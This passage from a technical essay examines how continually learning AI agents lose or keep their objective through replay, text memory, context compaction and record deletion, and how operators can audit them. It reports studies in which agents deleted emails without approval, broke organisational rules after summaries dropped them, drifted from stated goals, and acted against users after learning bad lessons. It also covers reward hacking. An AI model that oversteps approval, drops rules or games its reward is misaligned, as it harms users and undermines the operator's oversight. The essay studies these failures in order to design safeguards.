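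None of these experiments chose stored examples by rank or λ_min, or tried to infer an objective from the buffer. A direct test would train two copies of a model with replay buffers of the same size, one filled at random and the other with cases that separate the considerations reviewers care about. Both copies would then train on a long run of narrow work, such as shipping tickets. Researchers would compare how the copies handle new cases where speed conflicts with identity checks. They would also test whether a reward model fitted to each buffer alone predicts reviewers' judgements on those cases.

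## What deployed agents keep in text memory

Replay changes a model's weights, but most agents that learn after release do so by storing text. That text can still change what an agent pursues, because it is included in the model's input when the agent chooses what to do.

### Where notes can change the objective

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the life of a memory into stages that include writing, consolidating, retrieving, and revising or forgetting. The agent's objective can shift at any stage.

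To write a note, an agent must judge what an experience taught it. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests after every tenth round. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed because of a single bad lesson. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

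Retrieval determines which notes the model sees, and some of them may not apply to the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or cost-consciousness, changed the tool settings agents chose, even when the preference was irrelevant. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, agents chose degraded settings at rates of 38% to 83% with these memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. The researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios as a stress test, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

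The opposite problem is that a relevant note may rank too low for the agent to retrieve it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. If the marketplace's agent reads only the five notes that best match "account change", 200 notes about password resets could outrank the one about bank accounts. Anyone who inspected the file would still find that note and might assume the agent was using it.

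### How summaries lose an exception

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches this limit, the software running the agent has a model summarise the history, then continues from the summary alone. Engineers call this compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that the vast majority of popular agents use it, and that OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

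Suppose the marketplace gives its agent an instruction with an exception, and a month of address changes and shipping questions follows. The summaries might develop like this:

| Stage | What the agent can still read |
|---|---|
| Original message | Update account details when sellers ask, but don't change a bank account until the seller has confirmed their identity |
| First summary | Update account details on request; confirm identity for bank accounts |
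| Second summary | Update account details on request, with checks where needed |
| Third summary | Update account details promptly on request |

All of these versions work equally well for that month's tickets, because none of those tickets involves a bank account. But the third version is also consistent with an operator who doesn't care about identity checks. The agent writes each summary from the previous one, so it can't recover the exception later.

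*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss. Agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

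If each summary had independently lost the remaining rules at the first summary's rate, about 2.9 rules would have been missing by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, which suggests that a rule that survives the first summary is more likely to survive the next, probably because some models restate rules much more reliably than others.

Task scores did not reveal the problem, since those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely depended on how early compaction began. The agents could reread their files to see what they were building, but the rules weren't in any file. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

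These results don't show that losing a rule causes misconduct, because the cheating in the program-rebuilding runs began before the first summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, when sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

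In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar difference with seven other models. The models never broke a rule when the full history containing it was in context, but broke it in 30% of episodes after one compaction. In 81 episodes where judge models checked the summaries, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 40% when it didn't.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's personal data. Models follow many general norms because of their training, whereas an organisation's own rules may exist only in the agent's context. If a summary omits those rules, the agent reverts to its defaults. In 47% of episodes run with no rule, the models did what the rule would have forbidden.

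### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Agents also store complete past tasks and use them as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is correct, but it spreads errors to new tasks when the stored output is wrong.

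The three agents tested ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows their success rates in per cent.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
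| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. To check whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced their outputs with correct ones. This improved performance immediately. When the agent stored everything, or only what a language model approved, the gap between its performance with and without the corrections widened over time, as one would expect if new errors were building on old ones.

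Errors can also return after someone deletes the lesson that caused them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. An agent follows a bad rule, the record of its actions goes into memory, and the agent later derives the same rule from that record. If the marketplace deleted a note that said "skip identity checks", the agent could write it again after reading fifty tickets in which it had skipped them. The paper's evidence for this cycle is a set of associations between earlier and later lessons, so it is weaker than the evidence for direct copying.

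### Successes, failures and raw records

Keeping only successes worked best in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but their strictest filter compared each output with a known correct answer. A deployed agent usually has only a rating or a closed ticket to judge success by, and the refund that misled Shao and colleagues' agent had a high rating. Shao and colleagues also gave seven models records of past actions and feedback in sales, service, medicine and finance. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or others in 71.8% of cases with these memories and in none without them. One medical agent had learned to reassure people and suggest deep breathing, and it did so when the user had been shot. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average to 51.4%.

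A memory that holds only successes also lacks the contrasts with failure needed to identify an objective. A failure stored with a reviewer's correction can supply them, but without the correction the agent may copy the failure.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested an agent with a "corrective" mode, in which it studies failed attempts, alongside a successful one if available, and writes advice on what to avoid. On both benchmarks where they compared modes, another mode did better than corrective mode when used for every task. Choosing a mode for each task based on past results did better than any single mode. But the benchmarks covered simulated household tasks and online shopping, and measured only whether the agent completed them. The main argument for keeping corrected failures is that they help identify the objective, which these experiments did not test directly.

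The same researchers compared four ways to store experience on three benchmarks with three models:

| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Raw records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Lessons drawn from them | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Raw records, with lessons written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Keeping raw records alongside permanent lessons was no better than keeping the raw records alone. In a direct comparison across four model-benchmark combinations, discarding lessons after use raised the success rate by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points over storing them. Fresh lessons can suit the current task, and a mistaken lesson can't be retrieved once it is discarded, although its effects remain in the raw records.

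Raw records also preserve the wording of an exception, but this helps only if the agent rereads them. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve task scores, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. For the marketplace, it seems sensible to archive the original tickets and reviewers' decisions, derive working advice from them as needed, and put the few standing instructions where the agent will always read them.

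### Does a protected statement protect behaviour?

One way to do this is to keep standing instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues, who ran the email experiment, had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instructions to a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. Across three kinds of long session, the list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions, compared with 1% to 12% for the summaries alone. When a model then had to choose between an answer that complied and one that didn't, it chose the compliant one 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. Chen reinserted the rule after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and saw no violations in 189 episodes.

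Restating the instruction worked less well in the email experiment, where the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions. In the example Wang and colleagues describe, the summary now described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent that reads a rule alongside a conflicting summary may follow the summary.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, propose stronger protection for the statement itself. Their agent has a manifest, a file that defines its certified identity, and a cryptographic hash of that file, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the file. The agent's experiences go into a separate log that only allows additions. A fixed procedure turns the log into facts, which the planner can read but not edit. For example, if a robot repeatedly drops glass cups at a grip of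 15 newtons and succeeds twelve times at 25, the procedure stores a recommendation of 25 newtons, with a link to the evidence.

Qin and colleagues prove that no update to the facts can change the hash, because the hash is calculated without them. The proof does not cover behaviour. In their simulation, the learned facts reduced the planner's unproductive attempts by 79.8% while the hash stayed the same, and it would also have stayed the same if the facts had made behaviour worse. The marketplace's manifest could require identity checks while the learned facts recommended closing account requests within a minute. Any protection against bad conduct would have to come from another part of their design, a gate that checks actions against policy before the robot carries them out.

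Research on goal drift tests more directly whether a fixed statement fixes behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues developed a stock-trading simulation for this in their *Technical Report* (2025). They found some drift in every agent they tested, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and evidence that agents increasingly copied patterns from their own context as it grew. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, told the agent to maximise profit, while messages during the simulation urged it to consider the environment. They measured drift as

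GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

where B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the stated goal, B_other the money in stocks that don't, and B_total the whole budget. An agent with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3.

The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps when they started from scratch. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted, after its first 30 steps. The system prompt still contained the original goal, but several models continued the drift they found in the log. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently. In a version where the agent had to switch goals partway through, some models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

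Changing the stated objective didn't reliably change behaviour either. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Deployed models in late 2026 are more capable than the ones tested, and the effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered from an inherited log. A more explicit system prompt also helped some of them, especially GPT-5-mini. The results still show that an agent can have the right statement of purpose in its context and act on the history instead. Protecting that statement prevents one way of losing the objective, but the operator also has to test how the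 agent behaves with its accumulated memory loaded.

### Sharing a readable memory

Because stored text is readable, an operator can trace a lesson such as "refunds lead to high ratings" to the conversation that produced it and correct it. But other agents can read the lesson too. Menon and colleagues found that a capable agent can adopt a weaker agent's drift just by reading its log. Chen found that omissions spread similarly. An agent running on the model GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of episodes when GLM-5.1 also wrote the summaries, but in 53% when a DeepSeek model wrote them. Neither experiment used a permanent memory shared by many agents, so the size of the risk in such a memory is unknown.

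Sharing memory also helps keep the objective identifiable, because it pools rare cases. Suppose the marketplace randomly assigns 20 requests to change a bank account among its 50 agents. With separate memories, each agent has a 67% chance of never seeing one. With a shared memory, all 50 could learn from every reviewer's decision on those requests. However, if one agent wrote that identity checks annoy sellers, all 50 could read that too.

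The operator could get most of the benefit by sharing the original cases and reviewers' corrections immediately, while keeping each agent's lessons private until someone has checked them. Reviewers would have far fewer notes to read, and a mistaken lesson would affect the tickets of one agent instead of fifty before anyone caught it.

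## When stored data should be corrected or deleted

A retention rule that protects rare cases can also protect mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly approved a bank-account change in the marketplace's first week, the rule may keep that ticket for years because no newer ticket covers a similar case. A correct record can also become outdated when the company changes its policy. In both cases, the learner trains towards the wrong answer for as long as it keeps the record.

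### Purging early records

The simplest case is when engineers know that early data are worse than later data. In Kamalapurkar and colleagues' method, for example, the controller's estimates of how fast a machine's state is changing improve exponentially, so the first points in its history stack contain the largest errors.

Their algorithm is a version of the two-stack procedure described earlier that fills the new stack using the singular-value rule. It exchanges the stacks when the new stack's smallest singular value reaches a set fraction (0.95 in one simulation) of the maximum this value has reached in the training stack, if enough time has passed since the last exchange.

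The minimum time matters because the controller's estimates still reflect the old stack's errors right after an exchange, and points recorded then would carry those errors into the new stack. The proof requires a wait T that satisfies a condition of the form

(V − b)e^(−rT) ≤ b

Here V bounds a combined measure of the errors at the time of the exchange, b is the level to which that measure can fall with the current stack, and r is the rate at which it falls. With V = 10, b = 1 and r = 0.5, the wait is at least 4.4 time units. A similar condition applies to the estimator of the rate of change. The controller can calculate the wait at the start of each interval because the wait depends only on quantities known by then.

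The algorithm must purge its stack at least twice. The first purge removes the arbitrary stack it starts with, and the second removes that stack's replacement, which dates from when the estimates were still settling. Kamalapurkar and colleagues prove that if the signals stay informative long enough for both purges, the parameter error eventually falls below any chosen level, given suitable learning gains. The error goes to zero only if the features are exactly right and the signals stay informative forever, so that the algorithm can keep replacing its stack.

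The method's typical final error on a simulated robot arm with four unknown parameters was 0.27 with low measurement noise and 0.46 with high noise. The corresponding errors for concurrent learning with numerically calculated derivatives were 1.75 and 17.55. The two methods estimated derivatives differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from purging. The proofs leave out measurement noise. Purging remains in use, and *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) applies a two-stack version to the outer layer of a deep network.

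The approach depends on newer data being better, which follows here from the proof that the estimator converges. Newer records of an objective aren't guaranteed to be better. Reviewers may well judge more accurately after a few months of practice, but they may also get tired or start approving whatever the agent usually does. The singular-value threshold gives only partial protection. It would reject a new stack of fast jobs with a λ_min of 0.005 if the old stack had reached 1. But it checks only which situations the new stack covers, so it would accept a stack that covered safety well but whose safety scores were wrong.

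### When the true parameters change

If the true parameters change, records from before and after the change contradict each other. Glushchenko and Lastochkin (2022), in *Unknown Piecewise Constant Parameters Identification with Exponential Rate of Convergence*, explain that a controller that mixes these records can no longer track the true values, and that theory guarantees only that its estimates stay bounded. If the safety weight falls from 5 to 2, as in the earlier example, and the store contains one case from each period that depends only on safety, a learner that fits both will settle on a weight of about 3.5, which was not the true weight in either period.

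One remedy is to keep a separate stack and estimate for each set of parameters. This preserves the old records in case the old conditions return, as a holiday refund policy might. But the early versions require the engineer to know when each change happens, and later ones that detect changes themselves can keep adding stacks. Glushchenko and Lastochkin instead use a single estimator and an algorithm that detects each change after an adjustable delay. They prove that the estimates converge exponentially if the signals are informative enough between changes, including after the algorithm detects each one.

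That last condition would be hard for the marketplace to meet. If it revised its bank account policy in May and received only one relevant ticket that month, the ticket might reveal the change but leave no other data for learning the new policy.

Parameters that drift continuously are even harder to learn, since every record is slightly out of date. Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Estimation in Adaptive Control of Time-Varying Systems*, adjust the learning rates over time and prove that the errors shrink exponentially towards a bounded region while the signals are informative, but they don't prove that the errors reach zero. Similarly, if an operator's policy changes a little every week, the learned objective will probably lag behind it.

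### Removing records that disagree with the present

Purging a whole stack discards good records along with bad ones. Control engineers have also developed a more selective method, which compares the directions in which each stored point and the current measurements push the parameter estimates. If the estimates keep circling instead of converging, the algorithm averages the angle between each stored point's push and the current one, then replaces the point with the largest average angle. It ignores very small pushes, whose directions are uninformative, and it needs varied current measurements for a reliable reference. In simulations, this method allowed the estimates to recover after an abrupt change in the true parameters.

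The method works for a machine because current measurements come from the machine as it is now, so an old record that disagrees with them is probably out of date or wrong. With an objective, the current scores may be wrong instead.

Suppose the learner has the three stored cases from earlier, (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), with correct scores of 1, 1.5 and 5. Customers' ratings then replace reviewers' scores, and customers can't see whether the agent worked safely, so new cases with features (0, 1) score 0. If the learner gives one such case the same weight as each stored case, it settles on a safety weight of about 2.5. There, the stored safety case pushes the weight up and the current case pushes it down, so the angle between them is 180 degrees, compared with about 90 and 96 degrees for the two fast jobs. The algorithm therefore deletes the stored safety case, which was the only clear evidence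 that the ratings had drifted.

If the new case replaces it, the learner converges to a safety weight of about 0.02. Monitoring λ_min would not detect this, because λ_min depends only on the features and is still 1.

The algorithm does less harm when current work provides no evidence about safety. In March, the marketplace's shipping tickets would barely change the safety weight, so they would provide little reason to delete the bank-account ticket. The algorithm is dangerous when current feedback covers the rare case but is wrong. Anyone who could influence that feedback could also get accurate old records deleted, which is another reason not to automate this step.

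A safer version would use a trusted correction as the reference. In *Unlearning from Demonstration*, Sullivan, ElMolla and colleagues use a demonstrator's corrections of a robot's mistakes to find and remove the noisy examples that caused them. They change the dataset because learning from demonstration often has too few examples for the errors to average out. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues also start from a known failure and look for the training examples responsible. In both methods, somebody has decided that the behaviour was wrong before the search for bad records begins.

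An operator can also keep a doubtful record but give it less weight. Nezvadovitz suggests slowing learning for parameters that depend on uncertain measurements. If the operator doubts the stored safety case and gives it a tenth of its normal weight, λ_min is 0.105, about 21 times its value without the case.

### A change in the work or a change in what is right

Whether old records are still valid depends on what has changed. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift, in which new kinds of input arrive but the right answers to old ones stay the same, from real drift, in which the same input now has a different right answer. The marketplace's month of shipping tickets was virtual drift, so its old bank-account tickets remained correct. A new policy on identity checks would be real drift.

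Cossu and colleagues compared the two using images of handwritten digits. In the virtual version, a model always had to say whether a digit was odd or even, but saw only two of the ten digits at each stage. In the real version, it saw all ten digits at every stage, but the question changed, for example from "is it even?" to "is it greater than 4?". The table gives average agreement with the correct answers on current and earlier stages, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

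| Method | Virtual drift | Real drift |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from 500 stored images | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| A-GEM | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Random forest that detects drift | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The low scores under real drift are partly a result of the test, because no single model can give contradictory answers to the same image. Replay also learned the current question less well than the other methods did, which is stronger evidence against it. The stored labels were answers to old questions, so they pulled the network away from the new one.

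The network's input was only the image. If it had also included the question, the old and new labels would not have conflicted. The same applies to stored judgements. Suppose the marketplace adds a third feature, which equals the safety feature under the new policy and 0 under the old one. The old case (0, 1, 0) scores 5 and the new case (0, 1, 1) scores 2, and weights of 1, 5 and −3 fit both. The operator can then keep the old record without training the agent on an outdated policy. The extra feature adds an unknown weight, which only cases from the new period can determine.

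A missing feature can also make virtual drift look like real drift. Two requests to change a bank account might look identical in the records, although a reviewer rejected the first and approved the second. If the second seller had already confirmed the change by phone, the policy never changed and both judgements were right. Deleting the record of the first request would remove the evidence that confirmation mattered. The operator should therefore check whether the cases differ in a way the features don't capture before treating a contradiction as a change of policy.

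Some real changes also affect only a few situations. If the marketplace drops identity checks for sellers who use a security key, it should retire only the judgements that the new policy covers, because its judgements about everyone else still hold.

### Recognising an authorised change

According to Cossu and colleagues, "the environment itself dictates which knowledge should be retained or discarded." That is reasonable for predicting sensor readings, but a change in an agent's environment does not authorize a change in its objective. For example, if customers start giving high ratings to unchecked account changes, the marketplace's policy may still be the same.

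A dated instruction is the easiest way to show that a policy has changed. "From 1 May, sellers with a security key need no further identity check" states when the change begins and whom it covers, so the operator can work out which old judgements it replaces. A temporary instruction should also state when it expires. But a date doesn't show who wrote the instruction, and always following the newest instruction would be another form of recency drift.

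Recording where each judgement came from helps with that problem. If the operator discovers that one reviewer misunderstood the policy for a month, it can find all of that reviewer's judgements and correct them together, including those that agree with everyone else's. It can also find everything that came from a compromised account. However, a genuine source can be mistaken or lack the authority to change policy, so a support worker's note that checks are optional is only evidence of what that worker thinks.

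Approval by someone responsible for the policy is the strongest evidence, if that person sees what is changing. An approver who reads "update account-handling guidance" might not realise that the update removes identity checks. Showing the old and new judgements on a few past cases side by side would make the effect clearer. Approving every change this way would take too long, so this process is best reserved for changes that reverse an earlier judgement or delete one of the few records on a subject. Routine additions could go ahead with a date and a source.

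### Stability or openness to correction

An objective should arguably be hard to change because a continual learner receives far more routine feedback than deliberate correction. If a few weeks of ratings could override an old judgement, the agent's objective would depend on its most recent users. Wrongly deleting a record is also harder to fix than wrongly keeping one, because the deleted record may be unrecoverable. Old conditions may also return, making old records relevant again.

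The opposing argument is that the people who wrote the first objective probably made mistakes, and a very stable learner makes those mistakes permanent. Stability can also hide them, because if ten early judgements are wrong in the same way, a correct eleventh looks like the outlier, and any rule that deletes outliers would remove it. Even an agent with a good memory is hard to correct if it keeps following a withdrawn policy because most of its examples support it.

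Both arguments are right about different kinds of input. An agent can resist change from ratings and completed tickets yet respond quickly to authorised corrections if its operator treats the two kinds of record differently. Ratings could add evidence but never delete a reviewer's judgement, while an approved correction could take effect at once, even if hundreds of older examples contradict it. Cossu and colleagues propose pairing a fast learner with a slow one that consolidates lasting knowledge, which would fit this arrangement, although their proposal addresses changing data, not authority. The two arguments still conflict when the authorised people are mistaken, because protecting the agent from their errors would also mean letting it refuse their corrections.

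Instead of deleting an outdated record, the operator can label it with the date and reason for its removal and move it to an archive that the agent can't learn from. If the removal turns out to be a mistake, the operator can restore the record.

### What a deletion costs

Before deleting a case, the operator can use the information matrix to calculate how much information would be lost. The table shows the effect of deleting one case from the first speed-and-safety stack, again with Γ = 1.

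| Deleted case | λ_min afterwards | Time to halve the error in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.7 |
| (1, 0.1) | 1.000 | 0.7 |
| (1, 0) | 0.905 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.005 | 139 |

Deleting the safety case doesn't change the learner's behaviour at first, so a test the next day would show no problem. If the weights have already reached their true values of 1 and 5, they still fit the other two cases exactly, and training on those cases doesn't change them. But if later training pushed the safety weight towards 0, the remaining cases would correct it very slowly.

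Before deleting a record, an operator could therefore recalculate λ_min with that record left out, and ask for approval if the drop is large. *Smart Forgetting for Safe Online Learning with Gaussian Processes* uses a related idea for controllers, which forget a data point only if a condition on the system's stability is met. Applying such a rule to an AI agent's objective remains a proposal, because a large model's features keep changing.

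Deleting (1, 0.1) doesn't reduce λ_min in the table, but redundant records like this one help to reveal errors. With only (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the store, the learner can fit any two scores perfectly. If someone had recorded the safety score as 2 instead of 5, the learner would infer a safety weight of 2, and no other record would contradict it. The third case would expose the mistake, because those weights predict a score of 1.2 for it instead of 1.5. A second safety case with a score of 5 would expose it far more clearly. For rare and important situations, an operator should keep more records than the rank condition requires.

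### Erasure requests

Sometimes the law requires the operator to delete data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right has exceptions, including for records that another law requires the organisation to keep. Where the right applies, the operator cannot refuse solely because a ticket helps determine an agent's objective, and moving the ticket to an archive does not count as erasure.

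Erasure requests do the most damage to knowledge of rare situations. If one seller in twenty asks for erasure, the marketplace loses about 100 of its 2,000 shipping tickets and still has plenty of evidence about shipping. But if its only bank-account ticket belongs to one of those sellers, it loses all its evidence about identity checks. If two unrelated sellers had each supplied such a ticket, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 400.

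The operator can reduce the loss by replacing the record with a fictional request that has the same relevant details but no link to the person. A reviewer has to judge the new request afresh. In the speed-and-safety example, a replacement with features (0, 1) would bring λ_min back to 1. However, the replacement preserves only the details its author thought relevant, so any other clue in the original ticket that explained the reviewer's decision would be lost.

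For a linear model with fixed features, the operator could also keep totals instead of individual records. Even after every record is deleted, the learner can compute the weights of 1 and 5 from Ω and the sum of each case's features multiplied by its score, which is (2.5, 5.15) for the three stored cases. But totals protect privacy only if they combine many people, and here a single case supplies almost the whole safety entry. Totals also become useless when the network's features change, because the operator no longer has the original text to recompute them.

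Deleting a record doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Machine unlearning is a set of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data, usually only approximately, without retraining from scratch. Unlearning could cause a greater loss to an agent's objective than deletion alone. Deleting the safety case leaves the safety weight at 5 until something else changes it, but successfully unlearning the case could remove the weight too. The operator should therefore store a replacement judgement before unlearning begins.

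## Checking the objective against retained records

An operator who has corrected, archived or replaced a record still doesn't know whether the agent acts on the records that remain. To find out, the operator needs an audit set, which consists of retained cases used to test the agent but never to train it.

### Keeping audit cases out of training

Passing a test case is weak evidence if the agent trained on that case. A network can memorise twenty approved answers about bank accounts without learning when to ask for identification. It would then pass those twenty cases but might fail a new one.

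If the agent learns by storing text, the operator also has to keep audit cases out of its memory. An agent that writes a note about an audit case may pass next month's audit just by finding the note. The operator can prevent this by running each audit on a copy of the agent that includes all its accumulated memory, and deleting the copy afterwards.

The training store and the audit set need different selection rules. The training store should hold contrasting cases, while an audit set used to estimate how often the agent fails should be a random sample of the relevant kind of case. Hard contrasting cases are also useful in audits, but the operator should report those results separately.

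Keeping audit records separate from training records leaves the agent fewer examples of rare cases to learn from. If the marketplace has 20 genuine bank-account tickets, the agent can't learn from any that go into the audit set. Reviewers could write fictional requests for training and keep most of the genuine tickets for the audit, as long as the fictional requests aren't close copies of the genuine ones.

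### A check after each update

After an update, the operator runs the new version on the same fixed cases as the last approved version, several times each if its answers vary. Suppose the approved version failed 5 of 300 cases and the new one fails 13, with 3 failures in common. The versions differ on 12 cases, and the new one fails 10 of them. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this unfavourable would happen about 2% of the time.

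The check should compare each updated objective with the approved version, not just the previous one. If each update lowered the agent's safety weight by 2%, no single update would look alarming, but 50 of them would reduce a weight of 5 to 1.8.

Next, the operator re-estimates the objective from the new version's choices and reports the uncertainty. Suppose the agent makes 100 choices between options that differ by 0.4 in safety, and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the true safety weight were 5, the 95% interval would be roughly 3.5 to 6.5. If the weight fell to 2, the interval would be roughly 0.9 to 3.1, so the change would be clear. The operator could easily miss a fall to 4, because the two intervals would overlap.

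### What a clean result establishes

Suppose the new version passes all 300 cases. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of cases is a good approximation of this upper limit unless there are few cases.

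| Cases, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to cases like those in the audit set. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 tickets concerned bank accounts. An agent that mishandled all 20 would fail only 0.2% of all tickets, so it would pass a random audit of 300 tickets about 55% of the time. To learn how the agent handles bank-account requests, the marketplace has to sample them separately. Even then, the result wouldn't cover a new kind of forged document that doesn't appear in the stored requests.

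The cases also need to be independent. If the 300 cases are 30 requests in ten wordings each, they may provide little more information than 30 independent cases, for which the bound is 9.5%.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 cases, but among 50 such versions, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. A company with Cursor's five-hour training cycle would produce 50 versions in under eleven days. Reserving some audit cases for a final check reduces this problem.

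### Reconstructing a language model's reward

The estimate of the safety weight assumed that the operator already knew which features mattered. Three recent papers try to infer a language model's reward from its text, using features learned by a network instead. Each compares a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning and treats the later answer as the preferred one. The researchers chose the training reward themselves, so they could check how well they recovered it.

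*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) puts extra weight on the pairs of answers that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the inferred reward into parts to find those that encourage reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing the task well.

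| Method | Models and data | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | 70 million to 8 billion parameters; answers before and after training against toxic language | Picked the later answer in 75% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% with an 8-billion-parameter one |
| Patel and colleagues | 135 to 410 million parameters; 20,000 pairs per model family | Retraining with the inferred reward cut toxic answers to about 6%, against 9% with standard methods and 4% with the true reward |
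| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly a 7-billion-parameter model; 50,000 pairs; five known reward models | Rank correlation with the true reward of 0.81 to 0.89 |

Beigi and colleagues' method shows most clearly what such a reward represents. They assume that training made each answer τ to a prompt x more or less likely according to its reward, which on a suitable scale gives

R(x, τ) = log(π_E(τ|x) / π_0(τ|x)) + log Z(x)

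π_0 is the model before training, π_E is the model after training, and Z(x) is a quantity that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Calculating Z(x) is impractical, so the method trains a network to pick out the later model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the earlier model. Z(x) cancels in this comparison, so the reward is identifiable only up to a constant for each prompt. Ordinary preference data have the same ambiguity.

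To check the result, they retrained the original model with the inferred reward. In 46% to 49% of comparisons, a judge model preferred the retrained model's answers to those of the model they were trying to reproduce (50% would mean no preference). The inferred reward's correlation with the true reward rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, but didn't improve with 100,000.

For a continual learner, π_0 could be the approved version and π_E the updated one. The method would then reconstruct only what the update favoured. If an agent valued identity checks strongly and the update didn't change that, the inferred reward would give those checks no weight. An operator would need a second comparison, perhaps with the model before any safety training. None of the three papers tests a model that keeps learning after deployment.

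### Measuring the remaining ambiguity

Bou and colleagues score an answer as a weighted sum of fixed features from the language model. They begin with a broad probability distribution over the weights and narrow it as they add pairs in five rounds. They measure the remaining ambiguity with the logarithm of the determinant of the weights' covariance matrix.

Between one round and five, this measure fell from −196 to −897, while accuracy on pairs went from 76.0% to 75.2%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether data arrive together or in batches. If both versions saw the same pairs, the drop in the measure came from the approximation, not from extra information.

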